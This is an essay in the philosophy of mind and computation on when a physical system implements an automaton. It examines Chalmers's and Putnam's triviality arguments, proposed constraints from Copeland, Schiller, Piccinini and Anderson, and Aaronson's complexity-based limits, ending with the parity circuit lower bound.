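The obstacle disappears if different inputs always leave the system in different states. Chalmers calls a part with this property an input memory: it goes into a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. A paper tape on which a pen writes each input as it arrives would do. The tape doesn't add anything up or compare anything. But we can now label its states as a parity checker's:

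| Tape so far | empty | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | even | even | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

If the tape reads 01 and another 1 arrives, it becomes 011, which gets the label *even*. If a 0 arrives instead, it becomes 010, which gets the label *odd*. The two inputs lead to different physical states, so the same state no longer needs both labels.

The same recipe works for any automaton. Label the empty tape with a starting state, and label every other tape with the state the automaton would reach from there by reading it. If w is the tape so far and i is the next input, then

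> f(wi) = T(f(w), i),

which is exactly the strong conditional for that input. If the automaton has states that no sequence of inputs reaches from the chosen start, a dial supplies them as before, with a fresh tree of tapes for each new position.

Relabelling still can't supply outputs, so the theorem is that a physical system with an input record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. Chalmers notes that this removes the threat of panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere, because most objects don't have the right behaviour.

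He imagines a prime tester that receives a number and works out by exhaustive calculation whether it is prime. It outputs 0 at every step of the calculation and 0 at the end, whether or not the number is prime. A second device has no calculating parts and outputs 0 whatever it receives. The two have the same outputs for all inputs, so by the theorem the second device, with a dial and a tape attached, implements the prime tester. He finds this result "quite counterintuitive" and says that we seem to be stuck with it.

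Suppose the number 91 arrives and the tester tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on, one per tick, while it receives blank inputs. The tape first reads "91", then "91, blank", then "91, blank, blank", and we label these states "trying 2", "trying 3" and "trying 4". After five blanks the label is "trying 7", and after six it is "not prime", because 91 is 7 times 13. If the number had been 97, the tape would have had different entries and the labels would have followed the tester's calculation for 97.

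Nothing in the device finds the factor 7. To know which label belongs to "91" followed by six blanks, we have to test 91 for primality ourselves, and we read from the tape only which number to test and how long to continue. The calculation is therefore done in applying the interpretation map. The same is true of the clock-and-dial map, since we found the label for [i, j] by running the automaton for i − 1 steps. Both are simulating maps, which means that applying them involves running the computation, and the physical system supplies little or nothing beyond the time and, in the case of the tape, the inputs. The strong conditionals don't exclude such maps, because they constrain how the labels change but not how much work it takes to assign one. Parity takes little work, so the trick seems less objectionable there than it does for primes.

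Chalmers considers requiring that the states we label make a difference to what the system does, but doubts that this would work. The requirement would rule out the tape, since the device still outputs 0 when the tape is cut off. But if only effects on outputs count, it would also rule out the genuine prime tester, which does the arithmetic but outputs 0 whatever the result.

### How close functionalism comes to behaviourism

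Requiring strong conditionals does little to prevent Putnam's conclusion that functionalism amounts to behaviourism. Two people could be disposed to behave identically in every circumstance even though their brains work in very different ways. If each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded everything they saw and heard, then by the theorem each would implement every automaton that the other implements. A functionalist who identifies mental states with states of such automata would have to say that the two are mentally alike. Chalmers remarks that the need for cameras and dials isn't much comfort to anyone who hoped that inner workings would matter.

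He adds an argument that Putnam did not give and that needs no camera. The larger of the push-button lamp's two automata, which counts presses as 1, 2, 3, 0, implements the smaller one, since we can group 1 with 3 and 2 with 0. When a system implements both a larger and a smaller automaton, and both produce its behaviour, its mental properties plausibly depend only on the smaller one, and the rest is engineering detail. A standard theorem on minimising automata shows that any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one. Together, these claims would imply that two systems that behave alike are always mentally alike. The simplest such automaton for the prime tester that always outputs 0 has a single state, so all the tester's arithmetic would count as engineering detail.

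The theorem may also admit what philosophers call a giant lookup table, Aaronson's list of replies to every possible conversation, arranged as a tree. Any such tree in our world is finite, so its conditionals fail at the outermost branches, which might be a reason to exclude it. Chalmers doubts that this is fair, because a human with a finite lifetime has outermost branches too.

We can reject the principle that only the smaller automaton matters, or stop describing minds by automata whose states have no inner structure. He chooses the second and uses automata whose states are made up of separate parts.

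### How much the strong conditionals exclude

The counterfactual requirement may rule out more than the tape and the dial suggest. In the discussion under *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, a 2017 post about which systems can suffer, readers debated whether one could interpret a shaken bag of popcorn as running any computation. One of them quoted a paper, without naming its author, that counts the automata the requirement allows. It concludes that a given physical system implements at most a vanishingly small fraction of the automata it could implement if we were free to rearrange its causal structure.

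A system with ten physical states and two possible inputs shows why the fraction is so small. An automaton of the same size has a table with twenty entries, each of which can be any of ten next states, so there are 10²⁰ such automata. The system has one fixed pattern of transitions, so each way of labelling its states fits just one automaton. To implement a ten-state automaton, the map must use each label exactly once, which allows only 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 labellings, or about 3.6 million. The system therefore implements fewer than one in 10¹³ of the ten-state automata.

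Without strong conditionals the constraint is far weaker. A run of ten steps tests at most ten of the table's twenty entries, and the rest could be anything, so a single labelling is compatible with at least 10¹⁰ different automata.

So the requirement excludes a great deal, but this count compares a system with automata of its own size. The troublesome cases are automata much smaller than the system that runs them. There are only sixteen two-state automata with two inputs and no outputs, and a tape and a dial together implement all of them, except perhaps at the end of the tape. A tape long enough for a hundred binary inputs has more than 10³⁰ possible states. It can implement only a tiny fraction of the automata of that size, but it can still implement every small one we might care about.

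According to the quoted passage, a system still implements far too many computations to satisfy a critic who wants it to implement only one, or a handful. The passage's more modest claim is that some hypotheses about the mind become empirically substantive, since they restrict the candidates to systems with the right causal structure. Another comment in the discussion raises doubts about treating a physical system as a digital automaton with a definite set of states. It is hard to say what those states are for a brain, or for anything that we describe by quantum mechanics.

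### Parts that never operate

Some critics object to using strong conditionals at all to decide whether a system is conscious. Consciousness seems to depend on what is happening in the system now, but strong conditionals make it depend partly on what would have happened if things had been different.

Tim Maudlin developed this objection in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). Suppose a machine is conscious because it runs a certain program, and one part of it, needed only for other inputs, stays idle throughout a run. Blocking that part changes nothing that happens during the run. But it makes some of the machine's strong conditionals false, so the machine no longer implements the program and could therefore stop being conscious. Maudlin finds that incredible. He designed an imaginary machine in which nearly all the machinery is idle in this way, and concluded that computation can't be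 the basis of the mind.

In his paper on the rock, Chalmers discusses this argument only in a footnote. He agrees that such conditionals are part of having a computational organisation, and says that the argument needs separate treatment. His remarks on the videotape indicate his general answer, that cognition requires at least the possibility of working in more than one way.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, pressed the objection with a different construction. A machine whose inputs we know in advance follows only one path, like the lamp with its input held at "press". If we label a car's milometer readings suitably, they can match any such path over a finite period.

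Bishop therefore claims less than Putnam did. He says that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of a given program on a given input. Defenders of strong conditionals can agree, since they objected that a trace is less than a program. Bishop then argues that only the trace matters for experience.

Bishop imagines two robots, each with a red square fixed in front of its sensor. R1 runs a program that reproduces in fine detail the organisation of a system known to have experiences. R2 gets the same sequence of computational states from an open physical system under Putnam's map. Suppose that R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, because only R1 satisfies the strong conditionals. Bishop then goes through R1's program and, at each branch, deletes a sequence of transitions that the robot doesn't enter while it looks at the square. After enough deletions only a single path is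 left, as in R2, so at some point the experience of red must have stopped or begun to fade. But each deletion removed only code that was not running, and Bishop thinks it implausible that this could affect what the robot sees.

He modelled this on one of Chalmers's own arguments, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Bishop reports being told that the cases aren't parallel, because R1 is sensitive to its input while R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". The difference is real, because a chip that does the neuron's job preserves the brain's conditionals, including those about signals it never receives, while each deletion destroys some.

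Bishop replies that a loss of sensitivity can't matter in itself. Suppose damage to R1 cuts the link between its camera and the memory that holds the current image, so that the memory always contains a red square. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it. But its program hasn't changed, and it reads the same numbers as it did when the camera was pointed at a red square, so its experience should be the same, as when a person hallucinates red.

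The damaged camera shows only that a system can lose its sensitivity to the outside world without losing its experience, which Chalmers had already accepted. It doesn't show that a system can lose all its internal sensitivity and still have experience. The damaged robot's program would still respond differently if the image memory held a green circle, just as the visual cortex of a person without working senses would respond if something stimulated it. We only have to move the boundary of the automaton inward, to the image memory. After the deletions, the robot would not respond differently wherever we drew the boundary.

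The deletions are harder to answer, because someone who holds that running the right program is enough for experience has to accept that removing code that never runs can affect that experience. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah defends the requirement with what he calls a partial-brain argument, which he uses against gradual-replacement arguments in general. In an argument of this kind, surgeons remove a brain piece by piece while a device sends the remaining neurons exactly the signals the missing ones would have sent. The remaining neurons work as before at every stage. Yet hardly anyone would expect a full human experience when only a few neurons are left, so experience must have faded or stopped along the way without any change in how the remaining parts behaved. If that can happen here, it isn't a decisive objection that it would also have to happen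 in R1. R1 is still a reason for discomfort, because the deletions remove only code that wasn't active, while the surgeons remove neurons that were.

Both objections are about experience, and neither gives a reason to drop strong conditionals from an account of implementation. If somebody disconnects the division circuit of a pocket calculator while it is adding, the sum comes out the same, but the calculator no longer runs a program that can divide, as an engineer would readily say.

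Bishop's argument also doesn't show that a rock would have the same experience as the stripped-down robot, even if deleting idle code never affects experience, because a rock lacks working parts that the robot keeps. After the last deletion, R1 still has a processor, a memory and a sensor, each of which acts on the others. Bishop treats it as a copy of R2, but R2 takes its states from an open system under Putnam's map, and such a system needs no parts that correspond to a processor or a memory.

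## Requiring separate parts and real causes

A paper tape can be interpreted as a prime tester because each state of a plain automaton is a single label, which we can attach to any physical condition. Chalmers prefers the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state consists of components, just as a chess position consists of what stands on each square.

A state of such an automaton is a list, or vector, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], whose components each have a finite number of possible values. The transition rule has a separate function for each component, which gives that component's next value from the components' current values and any inputs. A component often depends on only a few others. For example, the next symbol on a square of a Turing machine's tape depends only on that square and the machine's head.

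Chalmers's condition for implementing one of these automata is roughly this:

> A physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton if we can assign each component of the automaton its own distinct region of the system, and map each region's states to its component's values, in a way that satisfies a causal condition. For every transition in the automaton's rule, if the regions were in states that map to the old values, this would cause them to enter states that map to the new values.

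Inputs and outputs need matching maps of their own. For every combinatorial-state automaton there is a plain automaton that simulates it, so combinatorial-state automata can't compute anything that plain ones can't. The two kinds differ only in what a physical system has to be like to implement them.

### A counter with two digits

A binary counter that goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00 has two components, a high digit and a low digit. The low digit flips at every step. The high digit flips only if the low digit is 1:

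| High now | Low now | High next | Low next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As a plain automaton this is a circle of four states, and any clock implements it if we label the clock's states 00, 01, 10, 11, 00 and so on. As a combinatorial-state automaton it needs two regions. Suppose we put two clocks side by side and use the first for the low digit and the second for the high digit:

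| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clock | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
| Low digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second clock | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
| High digit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These labels are correct for this run. But if the first clock had started one tick late, it would have been in c1 when the second clock was in d2. Both digits would be 0, so by the rule the high digit should stay at 0. The second clock would still go to d3, which we have labelled 1. No other labelling helps, because the second clock goes from d2 to the same state whatever the first clock is doing, while the rule makes the next high digit depend on the low digit.

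The same difficulty stopped a clock from passing as a parity checker, except that here the low digit replaces the taps on the case. The components of a combinatorial-state automaton serve as inputs to one another, which gives Chalmers a second way to handle the case of a person who can neither sense nor move. The automaton that describes this person's brain needs no external inputs, because conditionals of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then …" already provide the branching.

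The regions must be distinct. If we could define components however we liked, we could take a single clock and say that the high digit is 1 whenever the clock's label is 10 or 11, and the low digit is 1 whenever it is 01 or 11. The clock would satisfy every line of the table, but the two "digits" would be two descriptions of the same clock. Chalmers shows that without the rule about regions, any system that implements the plain automaton also implements the combinatorial one.

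### A record in every region

Chalmers then tries to rebuild the triviality argument against his own definition. An obvious attempt is to give each component its own tape. If an automaton has three components whose tapes read a, b and c, the system adds each input I to all three tapes. As with the two clocks, this fails because the first tape's next state doesn't depend on b or c.

So he lets every region copy all the others. A system in state [a, b, c] that receives the input I goes into

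> [abcI, abcI, abcI].

Each region now contains everything that the transition rule could refer to, and we can label its contents by working out what the rule requires. All the strong conditionals hold, even if somebody mixes regions from different runs. But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100 times as long, or about 5 × 10^47. For a system with n components, the records grow by a factor of n per step. With a billion components, far fewer than a brain has neurons, nine steps would make the records 10^81 times as long as at the start, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

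Such a system could keep its records short only by discarding distinctions that make no difference to the computation. In the two-digit counter, the region for the high digit could discard everything except whether the two old digits differed. That is the next high digit, so a region that works it out at each step is doing its part of the counting. A physically possible system therefore seems to have few ways to keep its records small enough to fit in the universe without performing the computation.

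Chalmers still thinks the exploding system should not count, even if it is only a logical possibility. He suggests requiring each transition to have a uniform causal mechanism rather than a "highly disjunctive" one, but he leaves the details open. The details may be hard to supply, because in one sense the exploding system is uniform: every region does the same copying at every step. It looks disjunctive only when we sort the records by label and find a vast and varied collection under "1". The requirement therefore seems to restrict which states may share a label, though Chalmers had doubted that anyone could make such a restriction precise.

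### Whether distinct regions are the right condition

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, agrees that the account depends mainly on the independence of the components. We can turn any list of values into a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes. The counter's states [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] become 1, 3, 2 and 6, and the transitions stay the same. The list notation therefore adds nothing unless we also add a rule about physical parts, and Sprevak argues that requiring "distinct regions" is both too strict and too weak.

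There are convincing reasons to think that requiring spatially separate parts is too strict. Several radio signals can occupy the same space at different frequencies, and a machine could use each frequency for a different component. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where only the timing distinguished one item from another. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data around while pointers keep track of it. He suggests that such a machine might implement a more complicated automaton in the ordinary way, and that a purely mathematical relation could connect that automaton to the one we care about.

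To show that the rule is too weak, Sprevak divides an open system into neighbouring regions. Each region is itself an open system, so Putnam's theorem applies to it, and we can treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs. With suitable labels, the regions together go through any sequence of states [S¹, …, Sⁿ] we choose. The two clocks suggest that it would be very hard to modify this construction so that the transitions have counterfactual force, although Sprevak says it is not. Each region would have to respond differently to every combination of states in its neighbours, and if it does so blindly, we again need records that grow explosively.

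Chalmers's assumption that a longer record needs a bigger region may leave a loophole. In classical mechanics, a particle's exact position has infinitely many decimal places, which could in principle hold a record of any length in a tiny space. But the slightest disturbance would change the later digits, and the transitions would no longer be reliable.

According to Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint*, Chalmers maintained in a 2012 reply to his critics that the rule about regions excludes the trivial cases, but conceded that it also excludes some reasonable ones. He again mentioned constraints on how natural the states are and how uniform the transitions are, without settling on either. Sprevak would rather define independent components by what the parts of a system represent, but this again raises Searle's question of whether anything represents a 0 or a 1 without somebody to interpret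 it.

Sprevak's complaint about generality concerns Chalmers's claim that we can redescribe every other kind of machine as a combinatorial-state automaton. He accepts that the redescription preserves what a machine computes, but thinks it loses how the machine computes it. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, and engineers can pair a simple head with elaborate data or the reverse. In the redescription, both become entries in one long list, and nothing requires different kinds of hardware for them. We could mark some entries as data and others as control, but models of the brain draw other distinctions, and he doubts that any single set of markings could work for all of them.

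Sprevak also gives the example of a Turing machine at square 1, which must pass every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas a component of a combinatorial-state automaton may depend directly on any other. This example is weaker because the translated rule can preserve the restriction by making each square depend only on itself and the head, and Chalmers requires the physical dependencies to match. Sprevak replies that this puts a fact about the machine's architecture into its transition table. Even if he is right, this shows that Chalmers's account leaves out some differences between real computers, but not that a rock is a computer.

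Sprevak's remaining challenge is metaphysical. A map relates a physical system to an automaton, which is a mathematical object, so the account appears to require that such objects exist. If maps depend on minds, so does implementation. These are serious questions in the philosophy of mathematics, but they arise equally when we say a room is 20 degrees, and they give us no reason to treat rocks and laptops alike.

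### Labels chosen after the fact

Many philosophers have tried to restrict directly how states may be grouped. Curtis-Trudel observes that the usual reply to Putnam and Searle is a constraint that applies in every context. Jack Copeland, who published a proof of Searle's claim in 1996, offered one of the simplest such constraints. Scheutz explains the proof in *Do Walls Compute After All?* We record the contents of every register in a real computer while it runs WordStar, then use the record to label parts of the wall, step by step. Copeland objected that the computer did all the computing. He required an "honest" interpretation, which must support the right counterfactuals and whose labels must not be assigned after the fact.

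The rule excludes the wall as Copeland describes it. However, the existence of a suitable map doesn't depend on when somebody writes it down. Putnam's omniscient being could predict all the rock's states for the morning and label them at dawn. A person could do the same for a clock and dial, because the labels follow from a formula. The clock-and-dial map also satisfies the strong conditionals, so it meets both of Copeland's requirements.

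Scheutz claims that an ordinary wall meets them too. He treats the wall's surface as the input area and divides an interval of time into infinitely many, ever shorter steps. He labels the surface's state during each step as the input symbol for that step, and the interior's state as the state the automaton should then be in. He argues that the labels aren't assigned after the fact, because the procedure covers every possible input string. In his view, the counterfactuals are "vacuously satisfied" because each labelling is defined for only one string.

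Both points are weak. Scheutz admits that the symbols have no systematic relation to the states of the surface, so the same surface state may count as a 1 when the string is 101 and as a 0 when it is 001. His procedure therefore produces a different map for each string, while implementation requires one map for all strings. And the demand for strong conditionals was meant to exclude conditionals that hold vacuously.

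He has a better point about why a wall can seem to run a program. A specification of WordStar on a particular computer refers to registers and operations, so we can ask whether an interpretation of it is standard. The specification of a plain finite automaton refers only to states and inputs, so almost anything that changes could be a standard example of one. He concludes that the whole approach of matching physical states to abstract states is wrong. Chalmers starts from the same weakness in plain automata, but he keeps the matching and requires it to be done part by part.

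### What may share a label

In a 2009 paper that Schiller describes, Peter Godfrey-Smith imagines a bucket of sea water working as a drinks machine. A drink costs 15 cents, and the machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three states (empty, 5 cents and 10 cents). Each coin dropped into the bucket leaves the water in a new state and makes a unique pattern of ripples. An engineer with enormous knowledge of the bucket could build a detector that releases a drink after some patterns, a drink and change after others, and nothing after the rest. Godfrey-Smith thinks that with the right detectors, any sufficiently complex system could behave exactly like an intelligent agent.

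His remedy is to limit which total physical states we may group under one label. If those states have to resemble one another, the bucket no longer qualifies as computing, because the states labelled "10 cents" needn't have anything else in common. Putnam's rock is ruled out too. But we also group very different states when we describe real computers. Sprevak points out that one computational state of a PC may correspond to electrical signals in different components at different places, and that physicists group very different arrangements of molecules when they speak of an object's thermal energy. To apply the remedy, we therefore need to know which resemblances count.

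Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them, each taking the other's place in the tree of the system's possible histories, without changing how the system behaves. Suppose the bucket has received one 10-cent coin, and we replace the state of its water with the state it would have had after two 5-cent coins. The next coin now makes ripples that the detector wasn't built for, and the customer may get no drink. Schiller doesn't allow us to rebuild the detector after the swap. In an ordinary drinks machine, both histories leave the same lever in the same position, so the swap makes no difference.

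A reviewer asked Schiller how swapping two states could cause a problem if they already respond to inputs in the same way under the map. He replies that each of the bucket's outputs is unique, so a swap would force us to redo the map. That answers the question for the bucket, but a clock with a dial produces no outputs, and our prime tester always outputs 0. If we swap two clock states labelled A, each still leads to a state labelled B, and the later labels are correct too. The swapping constraint therefore seems to rule out neither system unless we describe the tree of histories in finer physical detail, and then we have to choose how much detail to include.

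The constraint may also exclude too much. After a stroke, a patient's brain may use different circuits for an old task, and no one could swap states of the old circuits with states of the new ones. Schiller replies that the brain has become a new physical computer that runs the same computation. He limits the constraint to states within a single system, so it doesn't tell us when a silicon computer and one made of tin cans and string are in the same state.

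### Functions and information

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as Kersten summarises it, a computing system is a kind of functional mechanism, meaning an organised set of parts with a function. That function is to process certain physical variables according to a rule. The rule must be *medium-independent*, which means it refers to differences between the variables' values but not to voltages or chemicals in particular. A stomach doesn't qualify, even though it has a function, because digestion depends on particular chemicals. The account also excludes a rock, whatever the map, because a rock has no function.

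Functions also help explain errors. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, Piccinini requires a theory of computation to account for miscomputation. If a pocket calculator returns 13 for 7 + 5, then on a simple mapping account there is always another mathematical function that it is computing correctly. On the mechanistic account, the calculator has miscomputed, because its function is to add.

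Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* discusses rules, medium-independence and teleological functions together, and critics have questioned whether each is needed. Miłkowski favours mechanisms himself, but in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* he argues that medium-independence is redundant. He says that medium-independent properties exist at every scale, and he isn't persuaded that they have a special role. If he is right, the function requirement has to rule out more systems, and we have to discover the functions of a brain's parts before we can say what it computes.

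Piccinini has since developed a different criterion with the engineer Neal Anderson. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, they call their 2024 theory the robust mapping account. Its central requirement is physical-computational equivalence, meaning that the physical states must carry "neither more nor less" information about the unfolding computation than the computational states they map to. According to Kersten, the account also requires that the map respect the system's lawful dynamics and that every computational transition correspond to a lawful physical one. A description that lacks the equivalence is only *weak*. One that meets all of these conditions is *robust*, and it is also *strong* if an agent could use the system to compute.

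Kersten reports that they use this requirement against an argument modelled on Chalmers's. The clock and dial show why this works. We labelled both [1, 1] and [4, 2] as A. We can tell from [4, 2] that the system has come through C, D and E, but we can't tell this from the label A alone. The physical state therefore carries more information about the run than the label does. The tape fails in the same way. Tapes that begin with 91 and with 95 both end up labelled "not prime", but each still shows which number it started with.

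Ordinary computers leave traces as well. A chip that has just flipped many bits is slightly warmer than one that has been idle, so its exact physical state carries some information about the past that its present bits don't. If the equivalence had to hold for every physical detail, no laptop would satisfy it. If it needs to hold only for the variables that matter to the computation, we need a principled way to identify them, which the equivalence itself was meant to provide. Kersten asks instead whether the mechanistic account still contributes anything. Anderson and Piccinini think it does, and they offer their criterion to help improve it.

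### Three test cases

The table applies each rule to the clock and dial under the last section's map, to the device that outputs zeros and whose tape we read as a prime tester, and to a laptop running its usual software. I take Copeland's two requirements together.

| Rule | Rock with a clock and dial | Device with an input record | Ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct regions | Excluded if the computation has interacting components | Excluded unless every region keeps a full, exploding record | Allowed, though virtual memory needs a looser rule |
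| No labels after the fact, plus counterfactuals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only similar states share a label | Excluded for most automata | Excluded | Allowed if we choose the right kind of similarity |
| Swapping | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed | Allowed |
| Mechanistic account | Excluded, since a rock has no function | Excluded if the tape's only function is to record | Allowed |
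| Robust mapping | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed if we ignore stray physical traces |

Several of these rules limit how complicated the grouping can be, though they were proposed as rules about something else. The clearest case is the requirement of distinct regions. Suppose a system has ten regions with a thousand distinguishable states each. A lookup map for the whole system could label each of the 10^30 combinations separately. If we have to label each region separately, the map needs only ten lists of a thousand entries. But the labels within a region can still be as contrived as we like, and the exploding records rely on this.

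Requiring that similar states share a label, or that a uniform mechanism produce each transition, also seems to be a demand for simplicity. "Below 0.2 volts" briefly describes a great many physical states, while we may be able to describe Putnam's region A only by listing the stretches of the rock's history that belong to it. We may be able to answer Chalmers's doubt about unnatural groupings by measuring how long a description each grouping requires, without drawing a sharp line between natural and unnatural states. The ban on assigning labels after the fact perhaps appeals to us for a similar reason, since people can usually write down a successful map in advance only when it follows a fairly short rule.

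A system can match a computation state for state, with no loss of information, and still leave the interpreter to work out the results. For example, an ordinary twelve-hour clock can stand for the computation that starts from 1 and keeps doubling, subtracting 13 whenever the result exceeds 12. We label each hour h with the remainder when 2^h is divided by 13, so one o'clock is 2, two o'clock is 4, three o'clock is 8 and four o'clock is 3. Each hour gets a different number, so the labels neither lose nor add information about the hand positions. Considered only as automata, the clock and the doubling procedure are the same cycle of twelve states. But the clock supplies only the number seven for the seventh doubling, so anyone who wants the result must still work out that 128 divided by 13 leaves a remainder of 11.

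## Limiting the computing that the map may do

Whoever reads the doubling clock has to do the arithmetic, and so does whoever reads the tape as a prime tester. An obvious remedy is to limit how much computing an interpretation map may do. Aaronson proposes such a limit in his 2011 essay, in reply to the waterfall version of the triviality argument.

### A waterfall that computes any permutation

The waterfall is a natural one, such as Niagara Falls. Under the laws of physics, each initial state of the water leads to a final state. If those laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. Let s1 to sn be any n initial states, and let t1 to tn be the corresponding final states.

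A permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to n sends each number to one of those numbers, and never sends two to the same place. To make the waterfall compute σ, we label each initial state si with i and each final state ti with σ(i). With four states, two different permutations look like this:

| Initial state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Final state | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
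| Its label if σ sends 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Its label if σ reverses the order | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers can stand for anything, including chess positions. Mapping each position to its best move isn't a permutation, because many positions share the same best move, but we can make each final label distinct by including both the position and the move. The waterfall then takes every position on the list to a good reply.

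Putnam labelled one history of a rock, whereas this construction covers n possible histories at once. If the water had started in s3, it would have ended in t3, provided that nothing outside disturbed it. The requirement of strong conditionals therefore doesn't exclude the waterfall. But the construction doesn't label the states between the top and the bottom, so it shows at most that the waterfall computes a certain function, not that it runs a certain program for it.

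### Getting a chess move out of the water

Aaronson asks how we would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. We would have to encode the position as an initial state of the water, let the water fall, and decode the final state into a move. Computer scientists call such a procedure a reduction. It solves one problem (chess) by translating it into another (predicting the waterfall), using a solver for the second problem, and translating the answer back. A useful reduction has to be efficient and work for every position.

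With the labels in the table, the encoding is easy, because we only number the positions. But the decoding depends on a list that pairs each final state with a good move, and to write that list we need a chess program. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reasonable reduction from chess to the waterfall would have this fault. He puts it as a conjecture:

> For any chess-playing program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult it and needs similar amounts of time and memory.

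The claim is false if we replace the waterfall with a laptop running a chess program. Typing in a position and reading a move off the screen take very little computing, but a person without the laptop would have to do billions of steps some other way.

Even if the conjecture is true, the waterfall may be useful for something other than playing chess. A program that needs random numbers could perhaps take them from the spray, and it would then be reasonable to call the waterfall a source of random numbers, though still not a chess player.

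However, "similar" amounts of time and memory is too coarse a standard for easy problems. Suppose we use the laptop only to find out whether a number is even. A program could find the answer without the laptop using almost no extra time or memory, yet the laptop may really have worked it out. For such problems, we need a finer comparison between the work that the map does and the work that the problem requires.

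### Reductions that do all the work

Complexity theorists had to make the same comparison. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, on boards of any size, is in NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time program could solve every other problem in NP by calling a solver for that problem. Researchers have found thousands of NP-complete problems in physics, biology, industrial planning and logic, and a polynomial-time program for any one of them would give us polynomial-time programs for all of them.

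If we use the same definition to pick out the hardest problems within P, every problem in P qualifies, because the reduction can solve the original problem itself. For example, we can "reduce" the problem of finding a logic circuit's output to the problem of telling whether a number is even. In a logic circuit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Working out the output of a thousand-gate circuit for a given input takes about a thousand steps. The reduction works through the circuit gate by gate, then gives the evenness solver the number 2 if the circuit outputs 1, and the number 1 otherwise. The solver therefore answers yes exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

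Complexity theorists exclude such reductions by giving the translator less computing power than the problems it translates require. A common rule limits its working memory to about log n bits for an input of n bits. The logarithm of a million is about 20, so for a million-bit input the translator has room for a few counters and place-markers. It can read the input any number of times but can't copy it. Evaluating a circuit seems to require remembering the outputs of many gates at once, and nobody knows how to do it in so little memory. Under this rule, circuit evaluation is still complete for P, but evenness apparently is not.

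For the debate about minds, Aaronson concludes that the claim that a chess computation is equivalent to a waterfall has content only if we can translate between them in a model of computation too weak to solve the chess problem or the waterfall problem by itself. The maps for the tape and the doubling clock fail this test because whatever computes their labels can also do the computation.

His lesson is about problems, whereas the simple mapping account is about states and transitions. Selection sort and mergesort solve the same problem, so a reduction that takes little computing doesn't show which one a laptop runs. To distinguish them, we must also limit the computing used to label the intermediate states.

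### Parity, where there is a proof

Limiting the map to logarithmic memory still lets in some of the earlier cases. A program needs to remember only one bit as it reads a tape to tell whether the tape holds an odd number of 1s, so the input record from the earlier section would still count as a parity checker. To exclude it, we need a kind of map that can't compute parity.

One way to limit an interpretation map is to accept it only if constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute its labels. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, and its size is the total number of gates. As the number n of inputs grows, the depth must stay below a fixed limit, and the size may grow only polynomially. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.

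Two devices have each received a sequence of n taps or pauses. One is a toggle that flips at every tap. Its output wire already carries the parity of the taps, so the map needs no gates. The other is a tape that holds n separate marks, so its map has to compute the parity of n bits.

A circuit with only two layers of gates must be enormous to compute parity. Suppose that it feeds several AND gates into one OR gate, with NOT gates allowed at the inputs. If one of the AND gates did not depend on some input, then any string that made it output 1 would still do so after we flipped that input. But flipping an input always changes the parity, so the circuit would be wrong for one of the two strings. Every AND gate that can output 1 must therefore depend on all n inputs, so it outputs 1 for exactly one string. For three inputs we need four such gates, one each for 100, 010, 001 and 111. In general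 we need 2ⁿ⁻¹, because half of all strings have odd parity. A tape of a hundred marks would need about 6 × 10^29 gates. A circuit that feeds OR gates into one AND gate needs the same number.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, proved that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, however large that number is. They supposed that such circuits could compute parity and then fixed most of the inputs at random. Each input stays free with probability 1/√n, and otherwise a coin toss sets it to 0 or 1. With 10,000 inputs, about a hundred stay free. The circuit must still compute the parity of those hundred, or its opposite, but many of its gates have become useless. An OR gate with many inputs has almost certainly received a 1, so its output is fixed, and a gate with few inputs usually has hardly any free ones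 left.

Repeating this makes each of the lowest two-layer pieces depend on so few inputs that we can turn it from an AND of ORs into an OR of ANDs, or the reverse, without adding many gates. Its upper layer then has the same type as the layer above, so we can merge the two and get a polynomial-size parity circuit with one layer fewer. If we continue, we reach a two-layer parity circuit of polynomial size, which we have just seen is impossible.

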